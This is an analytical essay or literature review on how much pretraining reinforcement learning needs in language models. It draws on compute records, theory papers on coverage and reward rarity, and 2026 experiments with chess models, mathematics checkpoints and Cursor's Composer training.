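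*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment, explains the sudden improvement as mostly OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a new base, code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. The company could then apply all the accumulated improvements at once, on far more chips than it had owned when it trained the previous base. If this explanation is right, the steep line should flatten again. It seems plausible, but the data can't confirm it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) points out that it would help to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

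Other measurements make it harder to treat pretraining loss as a summary of progress. Techkoll reports that two broad indices of AI capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens of reasoning, so scores could rise for years while the loss barely moved. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. By Techkoll's account, he adds that large-scale RL brought big gains in capability to Anthropic's models with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's had never stopped falling.

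The records suggest that the two kinds of training can partly substitute for each other, as in Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, but that developers still went back to pretraining. They don't show how much a better base raises the return on later RL. Cursor has tested that link on its own models.

### What a new base discards

Post-training changes the weights of one network. A new base has different weights, often arranged differently, so its developer can't simply copy the changes and has to run the post-training again. In this respect, a new base is a small reset even when the methods stay the same.

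When Cursor moved to Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2, it abandoned weights that it had trained with more compute than their original pretraining took. It never named the base of its earlier models, Composer 1 and Composer 1.5, but that base can't have been K2.5, which Moonshot released months after Composer 1. If Grok 4.5 is the announced model, Cursor then abandoned K2.5 too, along with the training that made up 85% of Composer 2.5's compute.

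Much of what surrounds the weights does carry over to a new base. Kourabi and Patel describe a market in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where models practise tasks. A working copy of a shopping or delivery website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, which it reuses for later models. Companies also keep the logs of earlier runs and feed them into later training, including midtraining, so a new base can learn from its predecessors' attempts before its own RL begins. Cursor used earlier versions of Composer to set up practice environments for later versions.

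Of all this, only the logs and the environments that a model set up carry over training compute. How much compute they save is unknown. To measure this, a developer would have to post-train two copies of a new base model, one with the old logs and one without, and compare how much RL each needed to reach the same score. No company has published such a comparison.

Starting from scratch also gives up relatively little when compute budgets grow quickly. If the new model uses ten times as much compute as Composer 2.5 and its base combined, reusing the old weights would have saved at most 10% of the new budget, even if all the old compute had carried over. Cursor might reasonably give that up to choose the new model's size, design and training data itself. Its decision to start again is therefore weak evidence that the old compute had become useless, just as its earlier decision to build on K2.5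 was weak evidence that it needed K2.5.

Better methods further reduce the value of an old base. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to gains in compute efficiency rather than to more compute. Suppose that two years after a company trained a base, a new recipe can produce an equally good one with a quarter of the compute. A newcomer then needs only that quarter, so the old base saves its owner at most 25% of its original training compute. The same thing happened with OpenAI Five and Rerun, and it happens to a base model even if the method for further training it stays the same.

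## Theory: why learning from rewards needs a trained starting point

Compute records show that developers run RL on pretrained models, but not whether RL needs a pretrained model to work. Few developers would pay to test RL at scale on an untrained network, so much of the evidence comes from mathematics and experiments on small models.

### The chance of earning a reward

Suppose a task takes *T* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *P*, and it earns a reward only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, an attempt earns a reward with probability *P*ᵀ. For a task of 20 steps:

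| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a reward | Attempts per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | about 1,050,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | about 1,250 |
| 0.9 | 12% | about 8 |

Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate a 10,000-token attempt. At *P* = 0.5, one reward would take 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and about 1,600 rewards would take as much compute as Olmo 3's main pretraining run. At *P* = 0.9, one reward takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

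Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) avoids this problem because a model can learn from every step of an example answer, however poor its own attempts would be.

Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly, because models can correct their mistakes and a wrong method sometimes leads to the right answer. But on long tasks, a modest improvement at each step can still make rewards far more common.

### A solvable model of three training stages

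In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into a model of pretraining, SFT and RL that is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a list of *D* numbers, and only some directions in this *D*-dimensional space matter for the task. In pretraining, a linear autoencoder (a network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them) learns roughly which directions matter from *N* unlabelled examples. SFT and RL freeze what it has learned and train a single layer on top, which makes *T* yes-or-no decisions per attempt. In SFT, a teacher labels every decision, with occasional errors. In RL, the model earns a reward only if all *T* decisions are correct.

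SFT makes progress immediately, whereas RL begins with a plateau. With 12 decisions and random guessing, only one attempt in 4,096 earns a reward, so the weights barely improve. Each small gain in *P* makes the next reward more likely, and performance eventually rises quickly. Doing some SFT first raises *P* and shortens the plateau. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect in OLMo-2 1B, a real language model, on school mathematics problems. With RL alone, the model's reward stayed near zero at first, even though the model was pretrained.

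Pretraining also sets a floor under the final error. Since the later stages can't change the frozen features, they can't recover relevant information that pretraining missed. With the settings used in most of the simulations, and plenty of pretraining data, the lowest possible error per decision is about

3.2% × √(*D*/*N*)

Quadrupling the pretraining data therefore halves the floor, from about 0.63% with 25 examples per dimension to about 0.32% with 100. Over 20 decisions, the chance of at least one mistake falls from about 12% to 6%. SFT with accurate labels and RL both end somewhat above the floor, but their final errors fall at the same rate as the floor.

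Patel and colleagues then looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget among pretraining, SFT and RL. The best split gave pretraining the largest share, and using all three stages beat leaving out either SFT or RL. When labels were noisier, moving compute from SFT to RL worked better. As the total budget grew, RL's best share rose and then fell, because longer SFT also improved the final result of RL.

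These shares don't transfer to real models. In the simulations, pretraining goes over the same data 1,000 times, so by the paper's compute formula each pretraining example takes 5,000 times as much compute as one decision in SFT or RL. That affects how much of the total compute pretraining needs. Experiments on real language models are a better guide to the split.

The floor also depends on the features staying frozen. Real post-training usually updates all the weights, so it could repair features that pretraining learned badly. The analysis assumes linear networks and independent decisions within an attempt, and its budget leaves out the cost of obtaining labels. The explanation of the plateau is more robust than the floor or the shares, because it requires only that rewards be rare.

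### Coverage

Coverage is how readily a model produces good answers, whether or not the task divides into steps. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a best possible answer, so a lower number means better coverage. If a model succeeds half the time on one question and one time in 100 on another, its coverage is (2 + 100) ÷ 2 = 51.

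Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that poor coverage can make RL require a lot of computation for any algorithm of a certain broad kind. They measure coverage slightly differently, as the largest ratio of the ideal trained model's probability of giving an answer to the base model's. They also count graded answers separately from generated ones. An algorithm that chooses carefully which answers to have graded may need only a few grades, even if the base model is poor. In the worst case, though, it must still generate roughly as many answers as the coverage ratio, up to a cap that depends on how far training may move the model from its base.

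The proof uses a case where the base model rarely produces the one good answer, and the algorithm doesn't know which answer that is. The algorithm can sample from the base model until the good answer appears, or it can try settings of the trainable weights until one makes that answer likely. The number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of trainable weights. Foster and colleagues also designed an algorithm whose compute grows only polynomially with the coverage number, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning in their setting.

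The proof applies to algorithms that find answers only by sampling from the model or adjusted versions of it, so it doesn't cover a developer who copies good answers from a textbook. The setting corresponds to a network in which only the last layer is trained.

Exploring or checking answers step by step can greatly reduce the compute needed. If the ideal model is at most twice as likely as the base to choose each token, the ratio for a 20-token answer can still reach 2²⁰, or about a million. Under an extra assumption about the form of the ideal model, Foster and colleagues' step-by-step algorithm needs compute that depends on the 2 instead of the million. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows that if the base does no better than random guessing on a question, learning from final answers alone may take a number of checks that grows exponentially with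 the answer's length. Feedback after every token removes the exponential growth, but somebody must be able to judge an unfinished answer. With two options at each of 20 steps, a learner that checks each step needs at most 40 checks to find the right answer.

Next-token prediction can supply coverage because a model that imitates its data learns to produce the kinds of answers the data contain. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that coverage can improve faster than the pretraining loss would suggest. The paper assumes that the data already contain good answers to the task reasonably often, and says there is little hope otherwise. In its experiments on a graph puzzle, a standard measure of prediction error kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. Pretraining loss, which Pachocki treats as the measure to watch, is therefore an imperfect guide to how well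 later RL will work.

RL can also destroy good coverage, so a good starting point isn't sufficient with every algorithm. Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. A basic RL algorithm then makes that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, because the model shifts towards decent but inferior answers. Learning stalls for a very long time. A penalty for moving away from the original base model doesn't prevent this, but a strong penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model does, if the developer keeps replacing that version with a newer one.

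### Information per unit of compute

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. Late in pretraining, each token supplies about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Tasks that take a person an hour or more may need a million tokens, which widens the gap another hundredfold. Ord suspects that RL will therefore produce deep ability in the tasks developers choose and less of the breadth that came from pretraining.

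A better starting point makes each attempt more informative. A reward supplies a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. In the 20-step task, an attempt at *P* = 0.5 supplies about 0.00002 bits on average, because failure is almost certain. At *P* = 0.9, it supplies about 0.53 bits, about 26,000 times as much.

Ord says that these figures are upper limits, that partial credit could raise them, and that some bits are worth more than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, develops the last point. It notes that RL can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which would be surprising if only the number of bits mattered. Its explanation is that most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task, whereas all the information in a reward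 concerns success at the task being trained.

An experiment in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion weights, and trained only 13 numbers, totalling 208 bits (26 bytes), that adjust how the model combines patterns already in its weights. RL on 7,500 school mathematics problems raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, whereas SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The RL run produced about 90,000 rewards (four attempts per problem in each of three passes), so even at most one bit per reward, the rewards could supply far more than 208 bits.

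Part of that gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, since the untrained model scored 88% on these problems in another evaluation in the same paper. The results are more convincing on a wider set of mathematics tests, where training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights. But Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

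There is also a theoretical reply in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). It proves that when the data have good coverage, the extra data needed to learn from final outcomes, rather than from judgments of each step, grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. Under that condition, long tasks with a single reward at the end are harder to learn but not infeasible.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also infers from OpenAI's benchmark results that RL compute must typically grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on how RL scales. That criticism seems fair, though it doesn't affect the count of bits.

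These replies show that bits per FLOP is a poor measure of how much RL can improve a good model, but they also strengthen the case that RL needs a good model to start from. Twenty-six bytes can't store English and arithmetic, so nearly everything the trained model used must already have been in its weights. By Ord's rough figures, GPT-4's pretraining offered about 3 × 10¹³ bits. Collecting that many from pass-or-fail rewards, at 10,000 tokens per reward, would take at least 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens, 30,000 times as many as GPT-4's pretraining used. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that RL can move a model only a short way from its base and couldn't teach it a language from scratch.

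### Starting points without web text

The theory requires early attempts to succeed often enough to learn from, but it doesn't require pretraining on web text. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) pretrained small networks only on strings of 50 bits and their parity, which is whether a string contains an even or odd number of a given bit value. A quarter of the examples showed the working, bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the networks' most likely answers were no better than chance. But when the researchers sampled answers at random, about a quarter showed the working, and those were correct.

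RL could build on that quarter. Of 100 sampled answers, about 25 show the working and are right. The other 75 are guesses, and about 37 of those are right, so 40% of the rewarded answers show the working. If the network trains on the rewarded answers and repeats the process, the share rises to 57%. In the experiments, a small amount of RL raised accuracy from chance to 100%. For a simplified linear version, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that pretraining followed by RL learns the task efficiently unless worked examples are exponentially rare. These networks learned by next-token prediction, but from a tiny artificial dataset.

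*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) tests agents that navigate a simple grid and receive a reward only when they succeed. Agents that started from scratch learned nothing, while pretrained ones improved, although the task involved no language.

Easier tasks can also supply early rewards. At *P* = 0.5, a model completes a two-step task a quarter of the time, so it can improve on such tasks before attempting 20-step ones. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), RL on final answers succeeded when the training set included simple problems and failed when it contained only hard ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds that models progress from shorter tasks to longer ones when the lengths are close, but that large gaps cause long plateaus.

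When players of equal skill compete, each wins about half the time, so the result of each game provides close to one bit of information. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from scratch by playing against itself, but it needed an enormous number of games.

Running RL on random weights would thus take far too much compute for most long tasks, but a newcomer could begin from a better starting point. *N*, the compute a newcomer needs, depends on how little compute it takes to get one that is good enough. It could come from pretraining on text, a smaller set of worked examples, another model's outputs or a series of easier tasks that gradually get harder. Any plan to learn from experience alone would need something similar to produce its first successes. For tasks that call for broad knowledge, pretraining on text may well take the least compute, but that depends on which data exist and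 how much compute the alternatives need, and the theorems don't settle either.

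## Experiments that vary the pretraining before reinforcement learning

In theory, RL can begin only once a model sometimes succeeds. Researchers can test how much pretraining a model needs to reach that point, and how much additional pretraining helps after that point, by saving copies of the model at different stages of pretraining and running the same RL on each. Three groups published such experiments in 2026, using chess, mathematics and programming.

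### Chess models with different amounts of pretraining

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play chess. Chess suits this experiment because tiny models can learn it, a program can check every move, and the researchers know exactly what the training data contain. The models wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, and could not read or write English.

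Training followed the same stages as for ordinary language models. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion weights learned to predict the next token in records of human games. They trained on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens. In SFT, they trained on 33,000 chess puzzles. Each example listed several ways the game might continue and then the best one, so the models learned to consider options before choosing. In RL, a model attempted more puzzles and earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

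Shen and colleagues ran RL from 36 pretrained checkpoints, which covered four of the ten model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights). They scored the results mainly by pass@1, the share of new puzzles a model solves in one attempt. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more tokens also improved faster during RL. One formula combines the two effects:

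*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*W*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − 20)

Here *R* is pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty, and *C* is the RL compute in FLOP. *L* is the pretraining loss on games the model hasn't seen, *W* is the number of weights in the model, and *T* is the number of pretraining tokens. The bracket equals zero when *C* is 10²⁰, so *f*(*L*) is the predicted score at that amount of RL compute. The function *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

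The best fit for the first function was *f*(*L*) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85*L*). Under this fit, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 58% to 61%, but it raises the predicted score from 14% to 24%. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens raised the second function, *g*, by about 0.017, so each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 1.7 percentage points more to the score. The number of weights had a smaller effect on *g*.

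Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their scores after RL. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 in size if the orders matched perfectly, was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. But some of these scores are extrapolated. Even 5,000 steps of RL on a model with 20 million weights take less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, so its score at 10²⁰ comes from extending a fitted line. The correlation was also already 0.92 before RL began, and much of it reflects a lead that models with better pretraining already had and kept during RL.

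The formula also predicted runs it hadn't been fitted to fairly well. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out all the runs of one size, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes, but 4.8 points for the largest. The formula was therefore least accurate at predicting larger models from smaller ones, which is what a forecaster would want to do.

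Even unlimited RL may not make up for weak pretraining. The 20-million-weight models trained long enough for their scores to begin leveling off, which let Shen and colleagues estimate the score each would reach with unlimited RL. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. If they are right, better pretraining saves RL compute and also allows scores that this kind of RL would never reach from a weaker start. But the estimates extend well beyond the measured scores and cover only one model size.

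To test the pattern on text, Shen and colleagues also pretrained a language model with about 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and ran the same SFT and RL on each. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to chess. However, they used only one model size in the text experiment and didn't look for the best way to divide compute between pretraining and RL.

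### The best share of compute for RL

With a fixed compute budget, more pretraining gives RL a better starting point but leaves less compute for it. Shen and colleagues compared the possible splits for each chess model. For the model with 20 million weights, RL's share of the best split rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. They then used their formula to compare models of different sizes. RL's best share rose from about 20% at the budget where a model with 50 million weights became the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a model with 680 million weights did. Splits close to the best one score almost as well, but the upward trend remained when they allowed for this.

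These results are directly relevant to the from-scratch requirement because the budget includes pretraining. If a model's compute is split in the best possible way between pretraining and reinforcement learning, no other split reaches its score with less total compute. A newcomer using the same recipe would therefore have to repeat all of the model's pretraining, and the share of past compute that carries over would be 1.

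That holds only for this recipe. AlphaZero learned to play chess well through self-play, without human games, though it took far more compute. If an untried recipe needed less compute, that would lower the share too. The chess budgets also leave out some inherited compute. A pretrained model with 200 million weights wrote the continuations in the SFT examples, so even the least-trained chess model benefited from another model's pretraining. The budgets don't count the compute used to train that model or to write the continuations.

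The best split is also different for a developer who gets the base model for free. Cursor had downloaded the base for Composer 2.5, so it had reason to keep training as long as the added compute was worth it. The 85% that went into additional training therefore doesn't conflict with the 28% in the chess study.

In Patel and colleagues' mathematical model, the best share of compute for RL rises with the total budget at first and then falls. The chess study found only a rise. The results probably differ largely because Patel and colleagues let extra compute go to SFT as well, which left a smaller share for RL at large budgets. Every chess model received the same SFT, so extra compute could go only to pretraining or RL. The studies agree that better pretraining makes it worthwhile to put more compute into RL, which Patel and colleagues found when they held the budget for SFT and RL fixed.

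The chess formula might also miss a later fall in RL's share of compute. It assumes that every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, while the benefit of lower pretraining loss has a limit, so it favours RL at large budgets. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a local approximation and apply it only within the range of compute they observed. The rise within that range looks real, since it appears in the smallest model's measured runs, which don't depend on the formula. Finding out whether the share eventually falls would require repeating the chess experiment with larger budgets and varying amounts of SFT.

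### RL after 4 billion tokens

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked how early in pretraining RL starts to work. They trained a language model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL, each until scores stopped improving.

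RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a standard test set, with one attempt at each. RL alone raised this to about 18%. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 billion tokens for a model of this size, five times as many. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, without using the worked solutions in the SFT data.

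The 18% comes from a favourable run. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training, and Bansal and colleagues report the runs that succeeded. When they compared a successful and a failed run at 4 billion tokens, rewards on the training problems rose almost identically in both, so the failure was invisible during training. On separate problems, the failed run earned little more than the small reward for putting its answer in the right format. This instability had disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

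RL alone was less effective on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. It still improved the checkpoints, but SFT followed by RL scored higher throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to improve the base model. In one, they pretrained a model with 4 billion weights on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher than the smaller model both before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the smaller model. In the other, they kept the model at 1 billion weights and mixed in 10 billion more tokens, mainly mathematics. RL then improved scores substantially more, and RL alone matched SFT alone.

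Total compute predicts these results poorly. By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, training on the extra data took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while training the larger model took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP more than training the original. The extra data increased the gain from RL with about a fifteenth of the larger model's additional compute. However, over a billion of the added tokens were solutions to problems in the style of MATH, the test on which the researchers measured the gain. Data this similar to the test might improve general mathematical ability less than it improves MATH scores.

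More attempts per problem didn't make up for a weak start either. In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues compared RL with 5 and with 64 attempts per problem, on problems that were easy or hard for the model, and both settings ended at similar scores. The model learned more from each problem with 64 attempts, but with 5 it needed much less compute to reach comparable accuracy, especially on the hard problems.

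### Scores with several attempts

Pass@1 can rise because a model solves new problems or because it solves the same ones more reliably. To distinguish these, researchers also measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If RL raises pass@1 and leaves pass@16 unchanged, the model has mostly become more reliable on problems it could already solve within 16 attempts.

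RL raised pass@1 in all the chess models. It also raised pass@16 for the smallest model, but for the larger ones pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did. A developer who can generate and check many answers would therefore have more reason to favour pretraining than the pass@1 results suggest.

The chess study also shows how RL can have this mixed effect. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves, which made the correct ones harder to find by repeated sampling.

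In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the effect of RL depended on whether SFT came first. RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so RL refined those solutions and was less likely to find others. This fits the chess results, since every chess model went through SFT before RL.

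SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Cursor also used it before RL and got a different result. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that average performance and the best of several attempts both improved during RL on programming tasks. However, Cursor's SFT was short and followed a long period of further pretraining on code. Whether RL teaches new abilities or only sharpens existing ones is disputed, and the answer may depend on the stages before RL.

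RL and SFT also differ in how well they preserve a model's existing abilities. Bansal and colleagues tested their models on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics. RL left the scores almost unchanged, whereas SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Reusing a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the next stage will preserve everything gained from earlier compute.

### How much pretraining is enough

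Both main studies found that a better base model gives better results after RL. They seem to disagree about when to start RL because they treat its compute differently. Bansal and colleagues tested whether RL worked, running it until it stopped helping. Shen and colleagues fixed the total compute and found that starting RL sooner wasn't worthwhile at small budgets, because the extra RL didn't make up for the weaker base model.

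RL that starts early in pretraining may need more compute than the pretraining before it. Pretraining 1 billion weights on 4 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Bansal and colleagues' settings allowed ten passes over the training problems, with 32 attempts at each problem per pass. If there were 80,000 problems and each attempt took about 200 tokens (my guess), the attempts would total about 5 billion tokens. RL uses roughly 10 FLOP per weight per token by the chess study's method of counting, so it would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice the pretraining compute. Four billion tokens of pretraining can therefore be enough for RL to work without being the starting point that needs the least total compute.

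The content of the pretraining data also affects how much pretraining is enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic problems told as stories. They pretrained on one kind of story with problems of every length, and varied how many short problems from a second kind they included. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL failed to extend the models' skill to it, even though they had already learned the same arithmetic from the first kind. At 1%, RL could teach them to solve even the longest problems of the second kind.

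The experiments in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) needed even less data. Qu taught three small language models two operations on a five-digit number: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. All three models could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that required a mix of the two, even with 64 attempts at each. RL then failed to improve two of the models. One of these, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 6% of the problems in one attempt after SFT on 100 mixed examples, and RL then raised this to 45%.

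RL raised the third model, Gemma-3-1B, from zero to 48% without any mixed examples. Qu found that before RL, the model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes, too rare to show up in the test, were apparently enough to get RL started. This is the kind of threshold the theory predicts. But these models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the 100 examples show only how little may be missing after that, and the total amount of pretraining RL needs remains unknown from these experiments.

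Zhang and colleagues also found that when pretraining had already covered a type of problem well, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128. RL raised pass@128 when its training problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining and the models solved them only occasionally. This is compatible with the chess study, where more pretraining made RL more productive on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the larger and better-trained models had little left to learn, so they gained less from further RL. More pretraining probably helps RL until the model nears the top score on a task, after which RL has less to add. Developers can delay that point by choosing harder tasks.

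### Larger models and longer tasks

Cursor ran the test closest to commercial practice. Before training Composer 2, it tested whether further pretraining on code would improve results after RL. It gave three copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion weights, small, medium and large amounts of further pretraining. Each copy then went through the same SFT and RL. The copies with lower loss on Cursor's own code got higher rewards after the same number of RL steps.

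This suggests that the link between loss and later reward extends to much larger models and to practical programming. But three copies of one model are too few to show the shape of the relationship, and comparing them at only one step count doesn't show whether the better copies learned faster or just started ahead. Because all three began from an extensively pretrained model, the test shows that more pretraining on code helped, but not how much of the original pretraining was needed.

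The controlled experiments are much smaller than commercial training runs. The largest pretraining budget in the main chess comparison was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, at least 1.5 million times as much. RL's best share rose by about eight percentage points between the chess models with 50 million and 680 million weights, but the data don't show whether it would keep rising if compute grew another millionfold.

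The tasks are also narrow, since each chess puzzle or school mathematics problem has one correct answer. Shen and colleagues point out that chess separates reasoning from world knowledge and fluent language. Much of the value of pretraining on the web may come from that knowledge, so chess experiments could understate how much pretraining a general assistant needs. They could also overstate it if a broad model can learn a new task from far fewer examples than a chess model needs.

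Long tasks that require many actions have had much less testing. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* compares two otherwise similar models, one of which received 100 billion tokens of midtraining for such tasks. Both then went through the same SFT and RL. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the midtrained model scored 63.2% to the other's 61.2% before RL, and 63.0% to 60.4% after it. The experiment used only one random seed and 20 steps of RL, during which neither model improved. The researchers say the result doesn't show whether midtraining increases what RL can add.

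## What reinforcement learning adds to the pretrained model

Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain problem once in 200 attempts, and after RL it succeeds half the time. RL has made an existing ability more reliable, which researchers call sharpening. If RL only sharpens, developers need more pretraining compute to build a model that can solve problems the current base model never solves. If RL can also create abilities the base model lacked, developers can use it in place of some pretraining.

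### Base models with hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. It compares base models with RL-trained versions of the same models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test set, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and for problems with pictures.

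In one experiment, they ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| RL steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled pass@1, the model's success rate with a single attempt, but the model could no longer solve some problems that it could solve before. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of the problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning.

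Even if RL only sharpens the model, making it more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, further RL may still improve it a lot. After 450 steps, the model solved 28% of the problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts, so perfect sharpening would more than double the one-attempt score. Sharpening also saves compute when people use the model, because one attempt replaces many, and it helps with questions where nobody can check 256 answers to find the right one.

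The experiment is weaker evidence about what RL could do with more varied training. At 128 problems per step, the model trained on each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. By the end, it solved 42.5% of the training problems in one attempt, compared with 28.3% of the new problems, so it had probably memorised some of the training set. Memorisation may also have contributed to the fall in pass@256. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with RL for much longer could overtake the base model.

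### New skills from old ones

Longer training may add more. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, credit an earlier project called ProRL with finding solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks.

It is hard to tell whether a strategy is new when nobody knows exactly what the pretraining data contained. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing skills. They wrote 25 functions that each transform a string of text, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights what each one does. They then ran RL on problems that apply one function to the output of another, rewarding only the correct final string.

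The model improved on chains longer than those in its training, even though the test chains used functions absent from the RL problems. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. RL on single functions left accuracy on these chains near zero. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to two-function problems never raised accuracy on chains of three above 2.6%.

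Yuan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks can hide this kind of learning. If a base model can already solve most of a test within a few hundred attempts at each problem, RL puts little pressure on it to learn anything new, and averaging over easy and hard problems obscures whatever it does learn. On their hardest problems, where the base model's pass@k was near zero, RL raised it substantially.

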